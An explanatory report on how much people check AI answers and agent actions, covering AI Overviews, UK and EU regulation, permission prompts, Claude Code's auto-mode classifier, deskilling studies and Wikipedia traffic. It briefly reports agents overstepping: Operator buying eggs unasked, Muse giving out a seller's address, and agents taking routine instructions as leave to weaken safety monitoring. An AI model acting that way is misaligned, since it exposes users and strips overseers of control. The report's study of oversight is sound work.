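Google's reach alone doesn't give everything it offers a billion users. AI Overviews, which people see without asking for them, had over two billion users by July 2025. AI Mode had about half as many ten months later, as one might expect if using it took an extra step that many people skipped.

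Google could tell better than anyone outside the company whether people use AI Mode because they prefer it or because it is prominently displayed. If people in the November tests used it much less once the tab and the button were gone, prominence explained much of its use. It would be good evidence that they preferred AI Mode if they went out of their way to find it. Google hasn't published the results, and the figure of a billion users doesn't show that all of them would rather have an AI answer than a list of links.

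### What regulators require

In October 2025, the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Google had "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the CMA set rules for Google's conduct. Both the CMA and the European Commission have since acted in several areas.

| Action | What it covers | Who benefits most directly | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
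| CMA publisher requirement | Publishers' content in AI answers, and how Google credits it | Publishers, then users | Due to take effect on 3 December |
| CMA fair ranking measures | Objective ranking of ordinary results | Websites and rival services | Imposed in June |
| CMA user choice proposal | Choice of search service on Android phones and in Chrome | Users and rival search engines | CMA analysing responses |
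| European Commission investigation | Google's use of online content for AI | Publishers | Open at the last report, in late October |
| European Commission ranking decision | Google's favouring of its own services | Rival services | Decided in July |

The CMA's publisher requirement is the most relevant to checking. Google must let publishers keep their content out of its AI answers, explain how it uses that content, and give them figures on how users engage with it. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* also requires Google to take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, and give users "a clear means to access" them. The rules apply to answers shown to people in the United Kingdom. Publishers will not have the right to withdraw individual pages until March 2027.

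The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which sets out the reasons for the decision, shows that it was mainly meant to benefit publishers. The stated aim is to help them make informed choices about how they deal with Google. One reason the CMA gives for the rule on crediting sources is users' ability to test whether content is true, and it expects people to find it easier to identify sources and verify information.

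The proposal the CMA consulted on in January would have required Google to ensure that its AI answers were factual and to measure how factual they were. Google objected that this would reveal sensitive information to competitors and that publishers had no use for it. The CMA dropped the requirement for accuracy figures. It reasoned that only Google would have to publish them, so nobody could compare Google with other services, and that there was no evidence before it that Google's answers were less factual than theirs. It also judged that publishers would gain little from the figures. That may be true, but a person deciding whether to trust an overview would gain more from an error rate than a publisher would. Google must still explain the steps it takes to ensure and measure factuality.

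The CMA also dropped the idea that Google should credit content that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google had argued that this was hard to determine and could force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. It is hard to determine, but Huang and colleagues found that some cited pages contribute little to an overview, which suggests that users would benefit from knowing which pages contributed significantly. Depending on how strictly the CMA applies the final rule, the word "accurately" might cover a link to a page that doesn't contain the claim beside it.

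The right to withdraw content could help or hinder checking. If a good medical website keeps its pages out of overviews, the overviews may rely on worse sources. But Google must not penalize the website by ranking it lower in the ordinary results, so a reader who scrolls down could still find an account that hadn't shaped the AI answer. Stan (2026) writes in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google plans to offer the controls worldwide.

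Google also argued against giving publishers separate figures for overviews and AI Mode, telling the CMA that the two increasingly work as a single experience because people move between them in the middle of a question. The CMA did not require separate figures, but it expects Google to mark visits that come from its AI features. Publishers will then be able to see whether those visitors stay and read, but not how many people read an answer and never visited.

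The European Commission is investigating whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks competition law. Over the summer it asked publishers whether Google's controls were good enough, with answers due by 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*). In late October, five French publishers' groups added a complaint with evidence from the launch in France on 22 July. Fines could reach 10 percent of Google's worldwide revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

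In a separate matter, the Commission found on 23 July that Google ranked its own shopping, flight and other services more favourably than those of competitors. That finding does not cover AI Overviews (Rijo, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, 2026). A week earlier, the EU had ordered Google to share search data and open its Android phone system to rival AI services (Euronews, *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services*, 2026). More rivals could make it easier for people to compare assistants' answers, but they would still have to put the same question to more than one assistant.

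## Agents that act on answers, and the decline of step-by-step approval

When AI Mode answers a question, the user still has to act on the answer, for example by booking a table or buying a product. An agent is an AI system that takes such actions itself. Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services*, distinguish agents from chatbots, which answer only from what they learned in training, and from answer engines such as AI Overviews, which also search the web. Of the three, only agents book, buy or submit information on other companies' services.

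An agent acts in the user's place and usually makes some of the decisions too, because a request such as "order something for my back" leaves it to choose the product, the shop and the quantity. The user may never see the answer the agent acted on, so she may learn of a mistake only from its effects.

OpenAI found such mistakes when it tested Operator, an agent it released in January 2025. In one test of 100 sample tasks, Operator made a consequential mistake 13 percent of the time, according to Sherwood News. It emailed the wrong person, for instance, and set the wrong date for a reminder to take medication. Someone who relied on that reminder might not notice the error until they had missed a dose. OpenAI reported that further safeguards cut the error rate by about 90 percent, which would leave mistakes in slightly more than one task in a hundred.

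Some actions leave time to catch an error. If the woman who takes warfarin lets an agent order her painkillers, she can still read the packet before taking them. If the agent sends an email to the wrong person, there is no time to catch the mistake. Mistral, the French AI company, tells users of its Work agent in *Safety and approvals* that the stop button may not halt an action already under way, and that they should consider an action done once it has reached the outside system.

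The early agents therefore relied on permission prompts, which ask a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Operator was supposed to ask before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. Futurism pointed out that this undercut the appeal of an agent, since users could not leave it to work unattended. The safeguards also had gaps. AARP recounts that Operator "went rogue" and spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post columnist.

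### Google's information and booking agents

Google's search agents mostly stop before the final step. In May 2026, Google announced information agents, which monitor the web and send the user an update when they find something relevant. Someone looking for a flat could describe the price, layout and location she wants, and the agent would scan listings until it found a match. PPC Land reported that Google planned to offer these agents first to paying subscribers, in summer 2026.

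A user who gets an alert can check the listing for problems. It is much harder for her to notice a good flat that the agent passed over, because she no longer sees the rejected listings further down a page of results. A page of ten links also left out most of the web, but she could reword her search and see what changed.

Google's booking agents look for available times and prices. They began with restaurants, events and local appointments in the United States in November 2025, and reached British restaurants in April 2026. In May, Google announced that they would expand to other local services, including home repair and pet care, and that for some categories users could ask Google to phone businesses for them. The user still completes the booking with a partner, such as OpenTable or Ticketmaster. The partner's page should show the date, place and price again, so the user can check them before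 committing.

### What Dots and Muse ask people to confirm

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse are personal agents that can work for days across a person's accounts. Meta unveiled Muse on 8 September 2026 as an agent that can shop, send emails and plan trips (Bell, 2026, *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*). Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presented Dots as "always-on agents". Each has its own computer and works through the apps the user connects.

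Neither agent waits for a question. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus subscription. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which the agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The agent checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user might never have noticed the lower price, so here the agent adds a check that nobody was making.

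| Agent | What it can do by itself | What the user still does or confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Google's information agents | Watch the web and send alerts | Decides what to do about an alert |
| Google's booking agents | Find times and prices | Completes the booking with the partner |
| Dots | Pursue goals across connected apps, within the user's settings | Approves every purchase, with a security check |
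| Muse | Compare products and prepare an order while the app is closed | Approves every purchase; allows reading and sending email separately |

On 13 November, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a digital wallet that lets its Dots AI agents make purchases without seeing the user's card details. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). OpenAI expects people to delegate more of this over time.

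Muse could at first find products but not order them. On 1 October, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* that Muse would soon place orders in shops that use Shopify. Muse needs a new approval for each purchase, even when the shopper has connected the shop and saved a card (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026).

A fingerprint shows that the right person approved an order, but not that she read it. GeekRadar notes that a shopper could see the correct price for the wrong size of shoe and find the total plausible. The woman with the sore back could likewise approve an accurate, fairly priced order for paracetamol from a reputable pharmacy. To catch the problem with her warfarin, she would have to ask why the agent chose that painkiller, because the order summary might not include the reason.

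Both products also let people watch the work. Muse keeps a log of its actions and permissions, and users can open its browser session, take over, or stop the task. Dots now have an activity view with similar controls, described in *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). Like the links in an AI Overview, these tools let users check the work if they choose to. Neither company has published figures on how often people use them.

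### When a permission covers more than its owner expected

Purchases are easy to single out for approval. Other actions often run under standing permissions, which a person grants once and which then cover many actions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* sets out four levels for connected apps:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before reading anything or making changes.
- **Allow read actions:** It reads freely but asks before making changes.
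- **Allow low-risk actions:** It also makes minor changes freely, while riskier ones may need confirmation.
- **Allow all actions:** It carries out any supported action without further prompts.

OpenAI labels the last level as elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu. But some prompts include an "Always allow" button for a single app, so a user can turn off future prompts for that app just when she is most likely to want to dismiss the current one.

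Matt Robb was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September when Muse, acting under such a permission, negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out his address and arranged a pickup without his realising that anyone was coming (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). Robb was out when the buyer arrived at his building in Toronto. The buyer waited for about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

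Meta was investigating at the time, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Robb later attributed the pickup to a standing setting that let Muse reply to Marketplace messages, as EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports. He had expected Muse to ask for approval again before a visit. If his account is right, Muse may have done something he never meant to allow while staying within the setting, because every message it sent was a reply, including the one that contained his address.

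Companies that build agents can have similar trouble. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

### From approving each command to approving everything

Robb's case shows what can go wrong, but not how often. Rondina and colleagues note that most of the evidence so far concerns chatbots and answer engines, because agents are still new. Coding agents are the best-measured exception. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions on the company's public developer interface. Anthropic reports elsewhere that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

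Claude Code writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. These commands range from listing the files in a folder to deleting them. Under the original default settings, the user had to approve each action, which could mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

Many users reduced approval prompts by writing standing rules that let some commands run without asking. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created at least one such rule, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five percent allowed any command. Another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can also delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. Either way, at least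 about a quarter of active users had given up most of their control over individual commands.

Others turned the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permissions, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

Claude Code users approved everything automatically more often as they gained experience. In its February study, Anthropic analysed the sessions of people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent.

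### Less oversight or a different kind

Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. Users who approve each command can refuse one before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. The company argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, rather than approving every action, and it advises policymakers against requiring such approvals.

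This explanation is plausible, but checking may still have declined. If interruptions partly replace the refusals that beginners make at prompts, the extra four percentage points are not all additional oversight. Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks, giving them more time to interrupt each turn. The two trends are averages across everyone with similar experience, so they don't show that the people who approve everything are the same people who interrupt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that even experienced users let more than 90 percent of turns pass without stepping in.

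Users don't always interrupt an agent because they caught an error. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and in 32 percent of them users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had enough help to continue alone.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions can direct users' attention to the decisions that need it, but only if the agent recognises when it is uncertain. If it is confidently wrong, it won't ask, and users who have learned to wait for its questions may not check its work.

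Experienced users therefore seem to check less before each action and more while the agent works or after it finishes. This often makes sense for code, because a programmer can usually inspect the changes and undo them. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its developer interface were irreversible. But once Robb's address had been shared, reading the log could not undo it.

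Step-by-step approval also requires someone to be watching. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes a few months earlier. Few people are likely to follow every command for that long.

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent was improving over those months, so staff may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

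### An automated reviewer becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions. In this mode, a separate AI system called a classifier sorts the agent's proposed actions into safe and risky. It is meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's working environment. When it blocks one, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

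Users who had set their own default kept it, and anyone can still switch modes. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Auto mode removed a human check for users who had read every prompt carefully, but added an automated one for those who had switched the prompts off. While it is on, it also suspends the broadest standing rules, so a user who had allowed all Python programs has them reviewed again. A quarter of sessions started in bypass mode, so auto mode probably increased the total amount of checking for many people.

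Other companies have built similar reviewers. Gomes and McPeak describe one in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, built for the coding tool Cursor, which made it the default for new users. They argue that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them, so asking too often creates a safety problem. Their classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted in only about 7 percent of chats.

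Cursor's classifier can also do some checking that a person at an approval prompt would probably skip. For example, a command to run a file called "script.py" looks the same whether the script sorts a list or deletes a database, but the classifier can read the file before deciding. Gomes and McPeak tested it on 6,122 labelled actions from their colleagues' work and on invented dangerous cases, because real ones are too rare to supply enough examples.

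OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, offers automated review, but it is off by default and users have to enable it in the desktop app. OpenAI's *Permission modes* recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. Even that setting lets the agent edit files and run routine commands in its working folder, and it asks only before going online or outside that folder. According to OpenAI, Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with automated review than in manual mode. Some requests, including permission to control other apps on the computer, still go to the user, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

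### What people and the reviewer caught

Anthropic found that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code, and concluded that many users were clicking through by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't show this, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves around 99 percent of the requests that reach it.

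A controlled experiment gives much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing harmful could run. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode.

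The testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how often both stopped a command and how often neither did.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

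This kind of human review added almost nothing as a second check on auto mode. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so the two checks together would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands auto mode would have blocked in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. Data from Gusto, which adopted auto mode, suggests that it is more selective than that, since about 10 percent of sessions there included a block.

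Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action, comparable to deleting records from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested.

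This comparison comes from real work, where people had something to lose. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have worked more carefully or on less risky projects. The percentages also exclude sessions that the safety systems did not flag. The experiment is stronger evidence that the reviewer caused the difference, and the two results agree in direction.

### How far the prompts had worn down human review

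On these measures, having an automated reviewer approve commands made Claude Code safer. The human check it replaced was already very weak, and the earlier design seems to have helped weaken it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed level. Anthropic wanted to know whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", and people may have learned to click through them from years of seeing similar prompts.

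Fatigue within the session explains only part of the failure. Even early on, the testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other software, failed to recognise the danger, or cared little about somebody else's test environment. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The drop from 17 to 5 percent is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided when the dangerous command would appear. If people who clicked quickly tended to see more prompts beforehand, some of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

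Developers working on their own projects might do better than the testers because they know which files matter and would suffer from losing them, or worse because they have spent months approving the same commands. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the average could hide a minority who read every prompt and would have caught nearly every dangerous command. Auto mode is a worse default for those people, if they exist, than for everyone else. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the 89 percent figure may not hold for subtler mistakes.

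The experiment compared auto mode with one way of asking people for approval. It did not test a design that lets routine commands through and asks about only a few serious ones, so it does not show that people cannot check an agent's work. Anthropic's figures also suggest that people can be more demanding, since users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval and 3 percent of individual prompts.

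Plans and prompts are not directly comparable. A user may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach, but she has little reason to refuse a harmless command. Still, a person who rejects a plan has evidently formed some view of it. A plan describes the agent's proposed actions in terms she can judge before the agent takes them, and she sees far fewer plans than commands. Reviewing plans also lets her decide what the agent should do, while the automated reviewer checks the individual steps.

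On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, although its published data covered only Claude Code. The reviewer needs little information about the user to detect a command that wipes a database. It may have more difficulty detecting a mistake in an email or an appointment, which can depend on something only the user knows, such as whether she will be at home when the buyer arrives.

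## What happens to skills, sources and outside access when people stop checking

Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. They could have started reading the prompts properly the next day, but this would have helped only if they still had the skills, independent sources and access that checking requires.

The evidence of decline is strongest for access, because Google has withdrawn several tools that people used to check its results. There is also fairly good evidence that AI Overviews have reduced the number of readers who visit Wikipedia, but it is mostly an inference that independent sources are becoming scarcer or worse as a result. As for skills, several experiments suggest that people learn less when AI does the work for them. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is thin and disputed, and none of it comes from people checking search results.

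### Doctors who work without AI after getting used to it

The best-known evidence that people get worse at a task after using AI comes from colonoscopy. A doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

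*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI for colonoscopy. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). Allowing for the margin of error, the drop was between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

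*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that this before-and-after comparison was not randomised and covered a few months in one country. The season, a longer trend or a different mix of patients could explain some of the drop, although it persisted after statistical adjustment. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have got used to searching less thoroughly without losing any ability. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, mention an earlier study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. Doctors with this habit can presumably go back to searching thoroughly, whereas a doctor who no longer recognises a faint polyp would need retraining.

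Pedersen's team followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After losing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

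AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the AI was gone, neither group differed clearly from its starting level. Six doctors ended up lower, five higher and two about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures when researchers measured their performance. The Norwegian trial can't confirm this. It included no unassisted procedures during the period with AI, so nobody knows whether the Norwegian doctors' performance declined and recovered or never declined.

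A lasting loss also remains possible. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had practised for well over a year by the last phase, and that experience could have hidden a decline. Three of them did 25 procedures or fewer in that phase.

### People who learn with AI from the start

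Someone who has always done a task with AI may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several processes at once. Half could use an AI assistant, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

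The programmers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need for checking an AI system's work. The programmers without AI made more errors during the tasks and probably learned from having to fix them alone. The AI group wasn't clearly faster, partly because some people spent many minutes writing their questions to the AI.

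Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39 percent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent, close to the average for the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap lasts. Other studies retested novices later, with conflicting results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 students wrote code with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it got better marks for the code but did worse on a quiz about it, both immediately and 48 hours later. After two days, 41 percent of them could not recall a single line, compared with 4 percent of the others. However, recalling a line is a weak test of whether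 someone could find a mistake in it.

By contrast, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) found that learners who had trained with an AI code generator did no worse a week later than those who had trained without one. Those who had used it averaged 59.1 percent on writing code and the others averaged 49.8 percent, but the difference could be due to chance.

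It is harder to tell what is happening outside experiments. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records looked more like AI use improved more slowly. There was no such link among users on the team lists of two elite competitions. The paper suggests that these competitions, which forbid AI, select people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it. The study inferred AI use from patterns in the records, and people may have turned to AI because they were losing interest in practising.

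*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current evidence does not yet show whether AI is eroding learning at scale, which seems right. Experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. AI companies' usage records cover far more people, but they mostly show people using skills they already have.

### People who can check but don't

People can also keep a skill and not use it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs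 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to get some questions wrong.

In the first experiment, people's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. They consulted it on more than half of the questions, and using it made them more confident even when it had misled them. In the third experiment, the researchers paid people for each correct answer and told them after every question whether they were right. The payments and feedback raised scores, but a faulty chatbot still lowered them.

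The participants could evidently have solved more of the questions alone, so this was a change in habit, not ability. It wasn't necessarily foolish, since people had no particular reason to suspect sabotage. By the first experiment's figures, a chatbot that was right more than about 38 percent of the time would have raised the average score. The extra confidence is more worrying, because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer is unlikely to recheck it.

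Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to separate people's ability to solve problems from their willingness to keep trying. In the better controlled of their two experiments on fractions, 585 US adults worked through 11 problems. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. On those three, the AI group solved 71 percent and skipped 10 percent, while the group without AI solved 77 percent and skipped 7 percent. About half of the gap in solved problems therefore came from giving up rather than from wrong answers, although the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

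Those who had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers solved only 65 percent of the problems, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Again, people chose how to use it. Participants were paid the same whether they tried a problem or skipped it, so they might try harder on a question about their own medicine. Liu and colleagues measured performance within minutes of taking the AI away, so their study doesn't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

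Worries about this kind of reliance are older than chatbots. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), in *Google Effects on Memory*, asked students to type trivia statements into a computer. Students who believed the computer would save the statements recalled fewer than those who believed it would erase them. In another experiment, people were slower to name the colour of computer-related words after hard trivia questions, which suggests that the questions had made them think of computers.

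When Camerer and colleagues repeated the colour-naming experiment with a larger sample for a 2018 replication project, they did not find the effect. Schooler and Storm (2021) did find that people remembered saved information less well, but only when they had reason to think the saving process was reliable. The students remembered more when they expected to need the information, so their memories had not deteriorated. But people can't notice an error by using facts they never memorised. Peter Shulman, for example, could doubt the Ku Klux Klan snippet because he already knew the history.

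Judging a website is quite different from solving programming puzzles or fractions, so it is unclear how far these results apply to it. The one search experiment that researchers repeated a decade later was more encouraging, because German students in 2016 relied less on Google's ranking than American students had in 2005.

### Why a second source has to be independent

Even a skilled reader needs something to compare an answer with. Suppose an overview is wrong one time in ten, and so is a web page that someone researched separately. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only about one time in a hundred, so a person who compares them will usually see a disagreement when the overview is wrong. If the page's author copied the overview, the two will always agree, so comparing them won't reveal the overview's errors.

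The woman who takes warfarin might find three blogs that agree with an overview's claim that paracetamol is safe. If all three bloggers used an AI model to write their posts, she could be reading the same account four times. She needs a page by someone who looked at the clinical evidence. Somebody has to pay for that work or do it for free, and either way the author usually wants readers.

### How many readers Wikipedia lost

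Wikipedia is a good place to measure whether AI answers draw readers away from their sources, because the Wikimedia Foundation publishes detailed traffic figures. In the first version of *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, from February 2026, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated that AI Overviews had cut traffic to English articles by about 15 percent. They have since revised the estimate to about 5 percent.

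Both versions use difference-in-differences, which here compares the change in English Wikipedia after overviews appeared in the United States with the change in other language editions, whose readers mostly had no overviews yet. This assumes that all the editions would have changed in parallel without overviews.

The first version compared 52,262 English articles with the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. Average daily views per article fell by 242 in English, from 1,458 to 1,216, and by only about 21 in the other languages, from roughly 153 to 133. The difference between the two falls is about 221 views, or 15 percent of the English starting figure. But the average English article started with nearly ten times as many views, so it would have lost far more even if every edition had shrunk by the same percentage. Views fell by about 17 percent in English and about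 14 percent in the other languages, a gap of only about 3 percentage points.

The revised version compares percentage changes in visits that came directly from search engines to English articles and to their German and French versions, with around half a million articles for each language. From May 2024, when Google launched overviews for all US users, visits to the English articles fell by an estimated 5.45 percent relative to the German versions and 4.82 percent relative to the French. Together, these estimates imply about 100 million fewer visits a month.

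This estimate is better but still uncertain, because the gaps between the editions had already shifted a little before the launch. The effect is distinguishable from zero only if later shifts unrelated to overviews were at most 40 percent as large as the biggest earlier shift for German, or 35 percent for French. A comparison with Japanese gives a fall of 16.5 percent, but the researchers trust it less because the audience differs more and the period was shorter. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure.

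Overviews were also rare in the months after their launch. To cause a 5 percent fall that early, they would have had to appear mainly on searches that lead to Wikipedia. This is possible, since Wikipedia answers the kind of factual question that tends to produce an overview. But if English speakers took up ChatGPT faster than German and French speakers did, the estimated effect of Google's overviews would include some of ChatGPT's effect. On the other hand, many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and had no overviews at first, so the effect on people who did see them would be larger than the average.

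Wikipedia was losing visitors before overviews appeared. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* puts the loss at more than 1.1 billion visits a month over three years, a period that began about two years before overviews. The Wikimedia Foundation estimated that human page views fell by about 8 percent in 2025. Gulf News' *From clicks to chat* explains that the foundation tightened its rules for spotting bots after an apparent surge of readers from Brazil turned out to be mostly automated, and only then saw the decline. Search Engine Journal reports that the foundation blamed both generative AI and social platforms.

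The evidence on how ChatGPT has affected Wikipedia is mixed. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared languages in which ChatGPT was and wasn't available, and found no consistent pattern in page views, edits or the number of editors. King's College London, describing what appears to be the same research, reports that use didn't fall after ChatGPT's release but grew more slowly where ChatGPT was available.

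Losing readers affects checking only if it leads to fewer or worse articles. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research suggesting that volunteers write more when they have a larger audience, so a decline in readers could eventually lead volunteers to write less. They did not measure whether this has happened.

### Publishers that live on visits

Wikipedia carries no advertising, but many other websites depend on advertising revenue. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculate that a publisher that lost as many visits as Wikipedia did would lose between $10.8 million and $37.1 million a year in that revenue. The range is wide because the calculation uses industry averages for ad prices and for the number of ad slots filled on each page.

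Publishers' losses are less well documented than the changes in clicks on individual searches, which experiments have measured. Columbia Journalism Review's *Traffic Apocalypse* (July 2025) cited a Similarweb estimate that worldwide search traffic had fallen by 15 percent in a year, and attributed the fall to AI search. According to Social Media Today, the Wall Street Journal reported that HuffPost had lost more than half of its search traffic over three years. Nearly two of those years came before AI Overviews, so Google's ranking changes and readers' move to social media probably account for a good part of the loss.

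Google replied that total clicks to websites were stable and their quality was rising, by which it meant that fewer people immediately went back to the results (summarised in EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise*). Total clicks could be stable even if some sites lost many of theirs. Brandsit's *AI is taking readers away from Wikipedia* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation's review of global trends for 2026 put publishers' declines at 20 to 60 percent, with smaller websites the worst affected. Losses at these sites could matter more for checking than the total does, because a small specialist site may have the only independent account of its subject.

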